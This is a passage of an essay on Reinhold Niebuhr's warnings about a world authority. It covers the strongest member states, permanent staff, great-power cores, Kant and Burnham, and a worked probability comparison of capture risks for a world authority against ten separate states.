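Part of Niebuhr's argument about collective egoism is weaker when applied to a world authority. Hardly anyone would die for the United Nations, and the officials of a world authority could not count on the mass devotion that Niebuhr thought freed national governments from restraint. He believed that world government was impossible partly because people felt so little loyalty to the world as a whole. A critic who accepts this cannot also warn that people will worship a world government as they have worshipped nations. The critic can still warn of a different danger, that rulers without loyal subjects will rely on force.

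Niebuhr's account of hypocrisy applies even more to a world body than to a nation. When a national government claims to act for humanity, foreigners can point out what it stands to gain. Officials of a world authority would have a better claim to act for humanity than anyone before them, and no foreign government would be left to dispute it. It is harder to predict how much the authority would criticize itself. Its members would disagree more than the citizens of any nation do, so it would have many internal critics as long as they could speak safely.

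The effect that the psychologists measured would probably persist without a rival group. *Source of the discontinuity effect* (Winquist and Larson, 2004) separated the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of playing against one. Both made people compete more, but the evidence was stronger for belonging to a group. In the experiment on pre-emptive attacks, three-person groups attacked more often only when they faced a single individual. A world authority dealing with one weak state at a time looks more like that case than like two nations at war. A laboratory game is weak evidence about world politics, but it does suggest that a group may not become gentler when it has no equal opponent.

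A world body can also come to see some states or people as outsiders. The United Nations took its name from a wartime alliance, and its Charter still has clauses about "enemy states". Any authority that enforces rules will enforce them against someone, and its officials may come to regard those people much as nations regard foreigners. An AI authority that began with only some states as members would have actual outsiders from the start.

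The egoism within a world body, though, would mostly belong to a smaller group that spoke in its name. That group could be the strongest member states, a coalition or party, or the permanent staff.

### The strongest member states

Niebuhr's argument applies most directly to powerful states, because they would remain nations after joining. Their citizens would still be patriotic, and their delegates would still answer to governments at home. The accountability experiment suggests that people in this position are especially likely to put their own side first. Similarly, Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did.

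Accountability is usually the first remedy people propose for the abuse of power, but these results show why it matters whom an official answers to. A delegate who answers to only one country has a reason to treat a world authority as that country's instrument, and voters at home may well reward him for it. The results might not hold everywhere, since the women in the accountability experiment were students at one British university. The paper also mentions other research in which accountability made negotiators from a more collectivist background cooperate more.

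Strength makes players more competitive. Wildschut and Insko ran an experiment in which some players had more control than their opponents, either over the other side's payoff or over their own. Stronger players competed 80 percent of the time and weaker players 65 percent. The stronger players were also more concerned with out-earning the other side, which suggests that they cared about winning as well as about the money. When players had more control over the other side's payoff, strong individuals competed almost as often as strong groups, at 84 and 87 percent. Among strong players, power may therefore matter more than group membership, although the experiment was too small to settle that.

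The experiment lasted one round, so the weaker players had no chance to retaliate. In a lasting institution, weak states can withhold money, information or consent, and a strong state that will need them again has reason to treat them fairly. Strong states may also obstruct one another, as the great powers have done with their vetoes in the Security Council. The danger is greatest when one state no longer needs the others, or when the strongest states agree among themselves at everyone else's expense.

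### A coalition or an ideological party

A world authority would have no rivals, but a coalition within it would. An ideological party could also offer its members a cause worth sacrificing for and describe its victory as the victory of mankind. This closely resembles what Niebuhr described in 1932, though he was writing mainly about nations and classes.

Communism was the obvious case in Niebuhr's time. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* he had a good deal of sympathy for the workers' claims, but he did not expect their victory to end the selfish use of power. The Communist International, which Lenin founded in 1919 to lead revolutions everywhere, soon became an instrument of Soviet foreign policy. Its foreign members often went on serving it out of idealism, giving Moscow the unselfish support that Niebuhr had said patriots give their own nation.

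James Madison gave the best reason to worry less about coalitions. In *The Federalist* he argued that a large republic contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress the rest. A world body would contain more interests than any republic. Two states that disagree about trade may later be useful allies on fishing or migration.

Madison's reasoning works less well for a body with a single task. States that vote on many subjects can trade favors and change partners, but states that vote only on who may build one technology will probably divide along the same lines every time. Those that have it will want to keep their lead, and those that lack it will want access. The more cautious federalists preferred limited world government because it would have fewer powers, but this could also make it more vulnerable to a permanent faction than a government with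 wide powers.

### The permanent staff

The permanent staff of an international body outlasts its delegates and can develop interests that no member state shares. The classic study of how this happens is Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911), which concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Michels, a German sociologist who had been an active socialist, studied socialist parties and trade unions because they were the organizations most committed to equality. He reasoned that if a few leaders dominated even these groups, the cause must lie in organization itself. He found that a few leaders did dominate them.

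Thousands of members cannot meet every week to run a strike fund or negotiate with employers, so they appoint people to do it. The appointees become full-time officials and learn the finance, law and procedure that ordinary members do not have time to master. They also edit the party newspaper and set the agenda. Most members are grateful that somebody else does the work, and they re-elect the same officials until the officials seem to own their posts. An official who used to work in a factory does not want to go back there. Eventually the leaders identify the organization with themselves and take criticism of their own conduct as an attack on the cause.

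This account applies to a world body better than Niebuhr's account of nations does, because it doesn't require an outside enemy, popular devotion or unusual ambition. The staff's advantage would be largest in a technical field. A delegate serving for three years would depend on career officials to tell him what an inspection had found, and often to explain what was at issue.

But the egoism Michels described differs from the kind that leads nations to conquer, because his officials wanted above all to keep their posts and preserve the organization. He complained that socialist parties had become timid as they grew, because their leaders would not risk the buildings, funds and jobs they had accumulated. A world authority's staff with the same motives would ask for larger budgets, hide its mistakes and find reasons to continue after its task was done. These are real abuses, but they fall well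 short of tyranny unless the staff also controls force or something else that states cannot do without.

Michels also overstated his case when he called the tendency an iron law. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, in *Union Democracy* (1956), studied an American printers' union in which two parties competed for decades and members regularly voted the leaders out. Printers earned nearly as much as their officials, so officials could lose office without losing much income, and members had clubs and friendships that the leadership did not control. Michels himself concluded from his work that a single strong leader was preferable to what he saw as the pretense of democracy, and he joined Mussolini's Fascist party in the 1920s.

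A world authority could copy one feature of the printers' union by hiring officials for short terms, so that they would have jobs to return to and less reason to cling to office. However, many of those jobs would be with national governments, and an official who expects to return to one has a strong reason to please it while in office. The United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and lifelong careers make that rule easier to keep. But such careers also give staff the long tenure and specialized knowledge that, in Michels's account, allow officials to rule the organizations that employ them.

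## Preponderant power and the price of order without community

The more force a world authority had, the more harm ambitious officials or a dominant member state could do with it. Niebuhr thought such an authority would need a great deal of force because the world lacked community, which was also why he doubted that anyone could found one.

### Why a divided world would need more force

In the last chapter of *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr called it "axiomatic" that the less a community coheres by itself, the more it depends on power to hold it together. He found only two forces holding the world together, a universal element in people's moral ideals and a fear of anarchy that every nation had reason to share. He thought the fear was the stronger of the two, but weaker than the fear of a definite enemy. He concluded that "order will have to be purchased at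 the price of justice," because the world's first unity would take more coercion than is compatible with justice.

In *Power as the Instrument of Justice*, a BBC talk printed in October 1943, Niebuhr explained the role of force by starting with the family. Nearly all parents will use some physical force if a child defies them, but their authority seldom rests on it. Children also obey out of love and respect, and because they depend on their parents for a living, which Niebuhr counted as a covert form of physical power. Parents who use only force soon face a rebellion. National governments have a weaker version of the same respect. A new world authority would have none at first, so it would have to use force where an old government can rely on loyalty.

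Niebuhr thought that relying on force would make a world authority less just, partly because justice requires a fairly even distribution of power. People mostly get fair treatment when they can make trouble for anyone who denies it to them, and they cannot do that to a central authority strong enough to overcome all resistance. He also said in the talk that it would be a long time before any international authority was even as impartial as a national government, and that after the war the victors would have to judge their own cases.

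Niebuhr goes too far in calling this link between cohesion and force axiomatic. Nazi Germany had a common language and strong national feeling, yet its government terrorized its own citizens. He can only have meant that a divided community needs some minimum of force, and even that minimum depends on what the authority asks of its members. The Universal Postal Union has helped to move mail between unfriendly states since 1874 without any police, because each member wants its own letters delivered. States would resist much harder if ordered to give up their best weapons, so an authority whose only task was disarmament might still need a lot of force.

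A world authority might also hold overwhelming force and rarely use it, because rebels who cannot win may not try. Niebuhr noted that a child's respect may similarly include fear of a punishment the parents have never carried out. Rarely using force would save lives, but it does not answer Niebuhr's worry, because subjects who stay quiet when resistance is hopeless have no more influence over their rulers than subjects who fight and lose.

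### A core of great powers

Niebuhr was willing, at least in part, to accept the dominance of the great powers for the sake of order. He wrote in 1944 that only their preponderant power could supply the core of even a minimal world order, but that a mere alliance of them would become "an insufferable imperialism" unless others could restrain it.

He had been working toward this position for two years. In his essay on postwar plans, Niebuhr (1942) argued that nations never begin with large commitments, but can sometimes take a second step if events have forced the first. The war had forced the Allies to act together, so their wartime promises were the best available beginning for wider ones. He dismissed a federation open only to democracies as no less fantastic than a United States that excluded the Southern states with a poll tax, a fee for voting that kept most Black people and many poor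 whites from the polls.

Niebuhr gave the fullest version to British readers in a 1943 article for The Spectator. He argued that the alliance that won the war should be the nucleus of the world community, with its leading members supplying the power behind it. He wanted an overall agreement between Britain and Russia and between Britain and America that would be more than an ordinary alliance and less than a new League of Nations. The League had given responsibility to states that lacked the power to carry it out, and Niebuhr wanted the two to match. He expected the result to fall short of ideal justice, because an even distribution of power would, for the time being, invite chaos. Unity had to come first, but justice had to "follow hard upon" it or the arrangement would not last, so he wanted the rights of small nations written into something closer to a constitution than a treaty.

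Niebuhr's model for this was the British Empire, which had grown gradually and without a master plan. Two weeks later, a reader objected in a letter to The Spectator, *Factors of Cohesion* (1943), that people who praised the empire this way were thinking of Britain and the dominions British settlers had founded, and forgetting Ireland, India and the subject peoples. Even the settler dominions were a poor model, because they shared a single stock and their constitutional ties were loosening, while the world had to combine all its peoples and draw them closer.

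The objection weakens Niebuhr's program but supports his axiom. By the 1940s Britain used no force to keep Canada or Australia in the empire, but in India it jailed Gandhi and the other leaders of the Congress party in August 1942 and sent troops against the revolt that followed. Justice did not closely follow unity there, either. Britain dominated the subcontinent for about a century and left in 1947 without ever offering Indians an equal share in running the empire.

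Niebuhr was less hopeful about the great powers by the time he wrote the book. He noted that foreign conquerors had imposed the first unity on many nations, including England and Russia. Nobody could do that for the world, because it had three or four centers of power and none was "great and good enough". If the great powers failed to agree, the danger would be anarchy, and if they did agree, it might be what he called super-imperialism. He thought anarchy more likely, so he said it might be idle to estimate the perils of a world united by preponderant power. He was right about his own time. The alliance broke up within a few years, and members never provided the armed forces that the United Nations Charter told them to place at the Security Council's disposal. But he had only judged the peril remote, and the fact that nobody has united the world by force doesn't weaken his reasons for expecting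 injustice if somebody did.

### Lincoln and the order of the two tasks

Niebuhr held that a community must first subdue chaos and then keep the power that subdued it from becoming tyrannical, but that it must start the second task before finishing the first. His example was Abraham Lincoln, who said that his main purpose in the Civil War was to save the Union and was prepared to save it with slavery intact. It soon became clear that he could save it only by abolishing slavery. Niebuhr concluded that order comes before justice in the strategy of government, but that only an order that includes justice can bring a stable peace, because an unjust one "quickly invites the resentment and rebellion" that destroy it.

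Events after Lincoln's death fit this much less well. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South. White Southerners then took the vote from most Black citizens through violence, literacy tests and the poll taxes that Niebuhr mentioned in 1942. The Union still remained stable for most of a century. Whites in the North and South had made peace at the expense of Black citizens, who were too weak to disturb it.

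This is a serious problem for Niebuhr, because he said that the best hope of justice was that no order could be stable without justice. An unjust order breaks down quickly when the people it injures are strong enough to break it, but under preponderant power they are, by definition, too weak. His reassurance is therefore least reliable for the kind of order he was discussing. It is more reliable for a core of several great powers, which might need the goodwill of smaller states in their quarrels with one another, than for a single power with no rivals.

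### Force before shared values

Other writers of the 1940s reached similar conclusions about force, and most of them owed nothing to Niebuhr's theology. William Fox's warning against a world monopoly of force without shared values is one example. Fagley reported it while defending the Protestant churches' gradual approach to world order. He added that a world state might fail through weakness as well as tyranny, and that either could lead to a worldwide civil war as terrible as the international war the state was meant to prevent. Burnham (1947) argued in *The Struggle for the World* that abolishing nations would end international wars, but that people could go on killing one another and call it rebellion.

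Fagley also quoted Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who said that neither the Soviets nor the Americans would agree to a world state unless their own side ruled it. This is Fox's point in a practical politician's terms. Each side feared living under the other's force, and neither could be sure what values a monopoly of force would serve.

According to the review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, Hans Morgenthau argued in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* that a world state was ultimately necessary, but wrote elsewhere that world government could not settle the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist James Speer attributed this to "theoretical confusion". That seems harsh, since a world state can be necessary even when the conditions for creating one don't exist.

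Morgenthau borrowed three tests from John Stuart Mill. The people under a new government must be willing to accept it, willing and able to preserve it, and willing and able to do what it requires. Morgenthau thought the peoples of the world would fail all three. One can doubt whether he applied the tests fairly, since Mill did not require a people to have a fully formed society first, and many Americans at least said they were willing. Massachusetts voters had just endorsed world government by nine to one, as Adler mentioned on the radio in November 1946. But those voters gave up nothing by voting for it, and Mill's third test concerns what people will do once the government orders them to disarm or to admit immigrants.

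Morgenthau considered a world state made by conquest and called it "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". It would need millions of soldiers and police to control an unwilling humanity, and it would have to keep all of them loyal. The more force a government needs, the more people it must trust with weapons. Morgenthau usefully adds to Niebuhr the point that rulers who lack their subjects' consent still need willing enforcers, who come from the same divided world.

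### Burnham's world empire

James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who taught philosophy at New York University, took the argument furthest. He claimed that an empire would have to come before a world government, rather than result from its decay.

Burnham argued that a government needs courts, police and armies, and that enough of its subjects must believe that no higher power exists. It doesn't much matter whether they think God ordained the government or simply that nobody can defeat it. He then asked how separate communities had come under one government in the past, and found that it had nearly always involved conquest. The few unions that looked voluntary had a common culture and an outside threat, both of which the world lacked in 1947. Even these often failed to produce a union. The Greek cities had both, but Macedonia and then Rome subdued them one after another. The Italian cities of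 the Renaissance also had both, and Machiavelli explained the danger to them, but they still did not unite.

Atomic weapons made the matter urgent. Burnham believed that civilization could survive only if someone held a complete monopoly of them, and that only a power that dominated the world could do so. He thought the United Nations had already run into this difficulty, because it had made its atomic energy commission a subordinate body, while any body that really decided what happened to atomic weapons would outrank the Security Council. He saw no peaceful route to a monopoly, so he concluded that the United States or the Soviet Union would have to create one, at least partly by coercion, and he wanted the United States to do it.

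He defined an empire as a state founded at least partly on force or threats, in which one group of peoples has more than an equal share of power. He asked readers to imagine that New York and Pennsylvania had bribed and bullied the other colonies into a union and then kept control of the army and foreign policy. He thought such an empire need not be a tyranny, though he admitted that it might become totalitarian. Its one essential task would be to preserve the monopoly, and it could leave its subjects alone in most other things. He also predicted that its founders would call it a world federation or a world government.

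The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and nine states now have nuclear weapons, but none of them has used one in war since 1945. The choice he posed between monopoly and destruction was false, or at least premature, and his argument relied heavily on it. A writer who is sure that the only alternative is the end of civilization can justify almost any coercion.

Burnham's definition of empire is still useful because Niebuhr's great-power core very nearly met it too. A few nations would hold more than their share of power and use it to keep the rest in order. Niebuhr accepted as much when he said that idealists would call any workable scheme imperialism. He differed from Burnham in wanting several powers at the center, so that none could rule alone, and in treating justice for the weaker nations as part of the order's foundation. Burnham thought an empire might be decent, while Niebuhr thought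 it would have to become decent or fall. Niebuhr's view is more attractive but, given the history of the American South, no safer.

### Borgese's reply

G. A. Borgese, the secretary of the Chicago drafting committee, was an Italian writer who had left Mussolini's Italy in 1931 and refused to take the Fascist oath. He knew more about police states than most of his critics, and he agreed with Niebuhr that order without justice would be intolerable. But he thought Niebuhr's sequence was wrong, because if force came first, justice might never follow. The committee's draft constitution stated that peace and justice "stand or fall together".

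Borgese aimed this argument mainly at the supporters of limited world government. In the radio discussion that The Great Ideas reprinted, he said that a government whose only task was to prevent war could be at best "only a world police state". He said most of mankind would see it as free insurance for America, with other nations handing over their weapons and getting "a bouquet of nice words" in return. The drafters therefore wanted a bill of rights that the government had to carry out at once, a planning body to raise living standards in poor countries, and direct elections. They thought people would become loyal to a government that did something for them. Adler added that a government with so negative a purpose as preventing war could not last long.

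A body that can only forbid and punish gives its subjects little reason beyond fear to support it, so it can be more dangerous than its narrow powers suggest. Broad powers are dangerous too, because they are worth more to anyone who seizes them. They are also harder to obtain, and Borgese conceded that his constitution had little immediate chance of adoption.

Borgese also denied that the world had as little in common as Niebuhr supposed. Even the Soviets called themselves democrats, and Borgese thought this lip service mattered because a common language presupposes something of a common mind. This is his weakest point, because two governments that mean opposite things by "democracy" can use the word to accuse each other, as they did in the following years.

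### Two federations as tests

The United States is the obvious test of whether law can make a community. Niebuhr and Burnham both stressed how much unity existed before the Constitution. The colonies shared a language and had fought a war together, and people in every state admired their general, George Washington. Burnham added that the founding was partly a coup. The convention of 1787 had instructions only to amend the Articles of Confederation, but it wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states agreed. New York City threatened to secede from New York State if the state did not ratify.

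Borgese had a good reply in the Bill of Rights, which he mentioned in the broadcast. Alexander Hamilton thought it unnecessary and lost the argument. Several states ratified the Constitution while asking for such amendments, and North Carolina held out until Congress had proposed them. Guarantees of justice helped persuade reluctant people to join, and they came within three years of the new government's start, so order and justice arrived nearly together, as Borgese said they must.

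The same founding also involved an injustice that neither man's argument fully covers. Fagley quoted Hamilton's description of the Constitution as a compromise among "dissimilar interests and inclinations", and one of those interests was slavery. The delegates counted three-fifths of the enslaved population toward the slave states' seats in Congress and promised to return people who escaped. They sacrificed justice for order by agreement, but the enslaved people had no part in that agreement, which shows that consent among governments does not protect people those governments do not represent.

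The European Union is a better test for Borgese, because its members had fought each other twice in thirty years. Six of them pooled their coal and steel industries in 1952 under a common authority and a court. In a 1963 case that a Dutch transport firm brought over a customs duty, the court ruled that private parties could rely on the founding treaty in their national courts. That met Adler's requirement that a real government's laws bind people directly. The Union still has no army or police force that could compel a member state. National judges apply its law and national officials carry it out, mostly because they accept it as law. Someone relying on Niebuhr's axiom would not have expected so much obedience with so little force behind it.

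Some of the credit belongs to conditions that Niebuhr would have recognized. The founding members were neighbors with related legal and religious traditions, they feared the Soviet Union, and American troops protected them. The Union also has forms of pressure that do not look like force. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a rescue loan by about 61 to 39 percent. Their banks were closed and depended on emergency credit that the European Central Bank controlled, and within days their government accepted a similar program. Greece's position resembled the economic dependence within families that Niebuhr had called covert physical power.

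In 1952 the six governments that had pooled coal and steel also signed a treaty for a common European army. The French parliament rejected it in 1954, and the European Union's members still have their own armies. They have also kept the right to leave, which Britain used peacefully in 2020. Law could build loyalty slowly in Europe partly because a member that disliked the result could leave. A world authority that guarded a monopoly of decisive weapons could not let a member leave and build its own, so it would need force to keep members in, which the European Union has not needed.

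## Capture and entrenchment: the full argument tested

An authority strong enough to stop any state from leaving would claim to act for everyone. Niebuhr expected people with narrower purposes to use such claims. Anyone who captured a world authority could invoke its ideals as well as use its weapons, and opponents would have to explain why they were resisting an institution founded for peace.

### Universal ideals in particular hands

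In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr described two forces pushing nations toward a single community. The first was moral: for more than two thousand years, prophets and philosophers had taught that people have duties to strangers. The second was technical, as modern industry, transport and communications had made nations depend on one another. Niebuhr argued that a particular nation or party can take over either force and use it for itself. He was answering the many idealists who thought the two forces together made a world community practically inevitable.

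Nazi Germany took over the technical force, the inventions that made a world community necessary. These inventions also made world conquest look feasible, and Niebuhr thought the Nazis had shown "how easily universal forces in history may be appropriated and corrupted". The Nazis hardly pretended to serve mankind, since they believed a master race should rule it. A tyrant can therefore use the means of uniting the world without caring about the ideal of a world community.

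Soviet communism took over the moral force. Niebuhr counted the Marxists among his children of light because they sincerely wanted a just society for all, but he thought their creed had become a tool for people who wanted power. Russia's new ruling group reminded him of American business tycoons of the late nineteenth century. He predicted that Stalin would be to the early Marxists what Napoleon was to the liberal dreamers of the eighteenth century. In 1952 he wrote in *The Irony of American History* that the Soviet system had "distilled injustice and cruelty out of its original promise of a higher justice".

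Niebuhr found the same pattern in the later influence of Adam Smith and Giuseppe Mazzini. Smith had defended economic freedom for individuals and expected it to benefit every nation, but large corporations later used his ideas to resist political control. Mazzini, an Italian patriot, taught that a person's first duty is to humanity, yet Niebuhr traced a direct line from him to Mussolini.

The publisher Henry Luce popularized the phrase "American century" in 1941. In *Discerning the Signs of the Times*, Niebuhr wrote that Americans who thought the war had been fought for such a century were partly just seeing the world from their own country's position, but he also detected a conscious wish to dominate it. He compared the idea to the ancient hope that a Messiah would give Israel victory over its enemies. The Hebrew prophets had warned that a nation might carry out God's judgment on another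 and then fall under the same judgment for taking its mission as proof of its own virtue. Lovin adds that American dominance encouraged the hopes for world government after the war, and that it "often confused national interests with global necessity".

Niebuhr used these cases, which he did not think equally bad, to show that an ideal gives no protection against the people who take charge of it, even if its founders were sincere. A critic might reply that this claim is too easy to confirm, because everyone who acts on a universal ideal also has interests of their own. When the British navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade, it also extended British influence, but the people it freed were still better off.

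People can also hold a government to the ideals it has borrowed. In 1977 Czech and Slovak dissidents published Charter 77, which asked their communist government to honor the human rights agreements it had signed. The government could not easily denounce the agreements, so it arrested and harassed the charter's signatories. Western newspapers printed the charter when the Czechoslovak press would not, and the dissidents benefited from having a press outside the government's reach.

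### Why a captured authority might stay captured

In the early 1950s Tibor Koeves, an editor at the magazine *United Nations World*, invited Niebuhr to write for "The World I Would Like to Live In", a series meant to cheer readers up with pictures of a better future. Niebuhr sent an essay mostly about the dangers of the present, and Koeves eventually returned it. The essay contains two of Niebuhr's clearest statements about how tyrannies last and why they make mistakes.

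He wrote that a modern tyranny with a monopoly of power and technical means of terror "is not easily dislodged". His evidence was the Nazis, who fell only after they had drawn everyone else into disaster. Earlier tyrants had depended on many armed men whose loyalty they could not watch closely. Modern weapons let a smaller force hold down a larger population, and modern communications let the ruler supervise that force.

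Niebuhr also observed that governors of distant provinces become afraid to tell the truth to the people at the center, who have little contact with events and can go on believing their doctrine. He worried that the Soviet leaders would misread the West and start a war. Subordinates' fear can do as much damage inside a country. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Ignorance at the center makes a tyranny more destructive but does not reliably bring it down.

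Niebuhr was nevertheless hopeful about the Soviet case. The Soviets ruled many nations whose pride they had hurt, and he thought these nations could supply both the motive and the base for a revolt. Yugoslavia under Tito had already broken away. He believed that such harsh rule carried "the seeds of its own destruction" and that Soviet power might disintegrate without a world war.

That is roughly what happened, though it took almost four decades. Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send troops to save them, and the Soviet republics became independent two years later. National identity mattered, as Niebuhr had expected. But Eastern Europeans could also see richer and freer countries next door, and Gorbachev was trying to reform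 an economy that had fallen behind theirs. The Nazi regime was destroyed by foreign armies, so neither case shows how long a tyranny would last if it had no foreigners to fight or compete with.

A world authority that left national governments in place would preserve the bases of revolt that Niebuhr described. But the more power those governments kept to overthrow a tyrannical authority, the more easily they could also defy a just one, for example by hiding weapons from its inspectors.

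### The argument in six premises

Niebuhr never put the whole warning into a single argument. Readers have assembled it from what he wrote about human nature, groups and the postwar order, and they have added something of their own. It can be set out like this:

1. People who hold power are tempted to use it for themselves and to mistake their own interests for the common good. Niebuhr states this.
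2. Groups are more selfish than individuals and less able to criticize themselves. Niebuhr states this too, though he later reduced the difference to one of degree.
3. An authority over a divided world would need preponderant power. Niebuhr states this about even a "minimal world order".
4. Power that nothing balances leads to injustice. Niebuhr states this several times.
5. A world authority would have no outside rival to defeat it, shelter its victims or show them a better way to live. Later writers add this.
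6. Checks inside the authority would be weak. Niebuhr states a milder version, and readers often make it stronger.

If all six are true, a world authority has a serious chance of becoming a tyranny that its subjects cannot remove.

The evidence for the claims about rulers and groups justifies concern, but it shows a tendency with many exceptions. The claim about preponderant power is strongest for an authority that has to take weapons away from unwilling states. Niebuhr tied justice to a balance of power in 1942, and two years later he called "irresponsible and uncontrolled power" the greatest source of injustice. But injustice is not yet tyranny, since a government can unfairly favor some of its subjects for years and still leave office when it loses an election.

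The last two premises turn a risk of injustice into a risk of permanent tyranny. Niebuhr said that it would be hard to place moral and constitutional restraints on an alliance of great powers, and that constitutional restraints would never be fully adequate, but he said both were historically possible. Changing "hard" to "impossible" leads to a stronger conclusion than the one he drew.

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, clearly states the premise about outside rivals in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Somin favors free trade and very open borders, so he is not defending national sovereignty for its own sake. He values emigration because a person who moves to another country changes the government he lives under, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Nobody could leave a world government. He adds that free neighbors have been the greatest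 threat to totalitarian states, either by defeating them or by setting an example that made their subjects restless.

None of this makes tyranny certain. It would be certain only if every ruler gave in to temptation and no check ever worked, and Niebuhr denied both. He wrote that consistently selfish people would need a tyrannical government to keep order, and that democracy was possible because people are not consistently selfish. Even Somin puts the chance that an established world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at "far less than 50 percent", but he thinks the result would be so terrible that a much smaller chance should worry us.

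### Kant and a world without rivals

Immanuel Kant gave the same warning in the 1790s. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he wrote that many separate states, even at constant risk of war, are better than one power that absorbs the others. He argued that as a government extends its territory, its laws lose their force, and it becomes a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. Elsewhere he warned of "the most fearful despotism", which he said had already arisen more than once in states that had grown too large.

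Scholars disagree about what Kant feared. According to Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, some interpreters think Kant objected only to creating a world state by conquest, or to colonialism. Fang finds this unconvincing because Kant conceded that most states began in violence and still thought they could improve. Fang reads Kant as thinking that a world state need not be despotic but would be at greater risk of despotism than an ordinary state.

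Kant's definition of despotism resembles Niebuhr's idea of a corrupted ideal. A despot both makes and carries out the laws, and so treats the public will as his own. Kant thought any form of government could become despotic, including democracy. Fang argues that Kant put his hope in an educated public that discusses politics and gradually pushes rulers toward reform. A world state would weaken that public. Its business would be so remote from ordinary life that people would lose interest in it, and its rulers would have less reason to leave people free. In a world of rivals, a ruler who stifles trade and learning falls behind in wealth and then in war, so even a selfish ruler has to allow some liberty. A world ruler would have no rivals to fall behind, so he could let his state stagnate.

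The point about rivals is only partly true. Rivals have pushed some rulers toward liberty, and Gorbachev's reforms are a fair example. Other rulers have responded to rivals with conscription, censorship and secret police. North Korea has had a richer and freer neighbor for decades, and its government uses the threat from outside to justify its control. Removing foreign rivals would therefore remove both a restraint on tyrants and one of their best excuses for repression.

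Kant also expected large-scale despotism to collapse, so it would be terrible but not permanent. Those who fear a permanent tyranny need a reason to think that modern rulers could avoid this collapse. Somin takes one from the economist Bryan Caplan, who suggests that future rulers might live much longer, screen their successors for loyalty and use better surveillance to stop plots early. These are guesses about technology, but they address the two things that have ended most dictatorships, the dictator's death and betrayal by his associates.

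Philosophers have often treated the case against world government as settled. In *The Universal Republic*, the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi (2024) quotes Hannah Arendt's description of world government as "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny" and notes that John Rawls dismissed a world state simply by citing Kant. He points out that both were making predictions about how politics works, and he set out to test those predictions.

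He trained a statistical model on data from most of the world's countries over 120 years to identify the social, economic and cultural conditions that best predict whether a democracy survives. He then applied it to figures for the whole world, treated as one country with all its religions, languages and inequality. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he reports that this imaginary democracy would be about as likely to survive as the average country that has been democratic at some time since 1900.

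This is the best evidence against the view that a world state would be bound to become a tyranny, and it weakens the common belief that the world is too diverse for democracy. It does less to answer the premise about outside rivals, because every country in the data had foreign neighbors and the model could not estimate what happens to a democracy without any. The comparison with democracies since 1900 is also less reassuring than it sounds. They include Germany's, which Hitler destroyed in 1933, and Germany's neighbors survived to help defeat him, whereas a world state would have no neighbors. And Koenig-Archibugi was testing whether free elections would survive in a federal state, while a body of appointed officials controlling a decisive weapon would have no such elections.

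### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation helps show which assumptions matter most. The yearly risks in this table are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. "Capture" means a tyrant takes over, and "recovery" means the people get rid of him.

| Arrangement | Assumed chances each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent states | Capture 2%, recovery 5% | Each is captured about 29% of the time, and all ten at once about 4 millionths of the time |
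| One world authority that can recover | Capture 0.5%, recovery 5% | Captured about 9% of the time |
| One world authority that cannot recover | Capture 0.5% | 39% chance of permanent capture within a century |
| Ten states that can fall together | As for the ten states above, plus a 0.1% chance that all fall at once | All ten are captured about 0.25% of the time |
| Ten states that can go to war | 0.5% chance of a catastrophic war | 39% chance of such a war within a century |

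The 29 percent is the share at which captures and recoveries balance, 2 divided by the sum of 2 and 5. If the states' fates are unrelated, the chance that all ten are captured is that share raised to the tenth power. The authority that cannot recover has a 99.5 percent chance of staying free each year, which compounds to 61 percent over a hundred years.

The calculation favors the world authority by assuming that its risk of capture is only a quarter of a single state's. If the authority can also recover as easily as a state, it is the better arrangement on average, with people living under tyranny 9 percent of the time instead of 29 percent. If it cannot recover, it is less likely to be captured at first, but after about 67 years it is more likely to be in a tyrant's hands than any one of the ten states. Given enough time, its capture is certain, and halving the yearly risk only delays it.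 With even a 1 percent yearly chance of recovery, the authority would be captured only a third of the time in the long run.

Somin makes a similar calculation in the Cato Institute essay but gets it wrong. He writes that a 1 percent yearly risk of dictatorship adds up to a 37 percent chance over a century. But 37 percent is the chance that the democracy survives. The chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent, which makes his case stronger.

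The chance that all ten states are captured at once is tiny only if they are unrelated, and real states are not. Fascism spread across much of Europe in the 1920s and 1930s, partly because governments faced the same depression and admired one another's methods. Conquest also makes captures cluster. In the table, a shock that comes once in a thousand years on average makes the simultaneous capture of all ten states several hundred times more common. Even then, at least one of the ten would usually escape within a few years. But if a captured state needs free neighbors to recover, capture by such a shock could be permanent, and the chance of that within a century is about 10 percent. A world of separate states is safer than a single authority in this respect, but much less safe than the figure of 4 in a million implies.

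Including the risk of war changes the comparison again. If the ten states face a 0.5 percent yearly risk of catastrophic war, their chance of disaster within a century is 39 percent, the same as for the authority that cannot recover. At 1 percent their chance is 63 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is about 10 percent. A world authority might also have wars of its own. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist of the generation after Niebuhr, thought that the prospect of world government would lead people to prepare for world civil war. Adding a 0.2 percent yearly risk of civil war gives the authority that cannot recover about an even chance of ending in tyranny or civil war within a century.

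The calculation cannot settle which arrangement to choose, because it leaves out how bad a war or a tyranny would be and assumes that the risks stay the same for a hundred years. It does show that anyone sure of the answer must be relying on strong beliefs about the yearly risk of war and about whether people could recover from a captured authority. Niebuhr had views on both but never tried to put a number on either.

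### Whether the argument condemns every government

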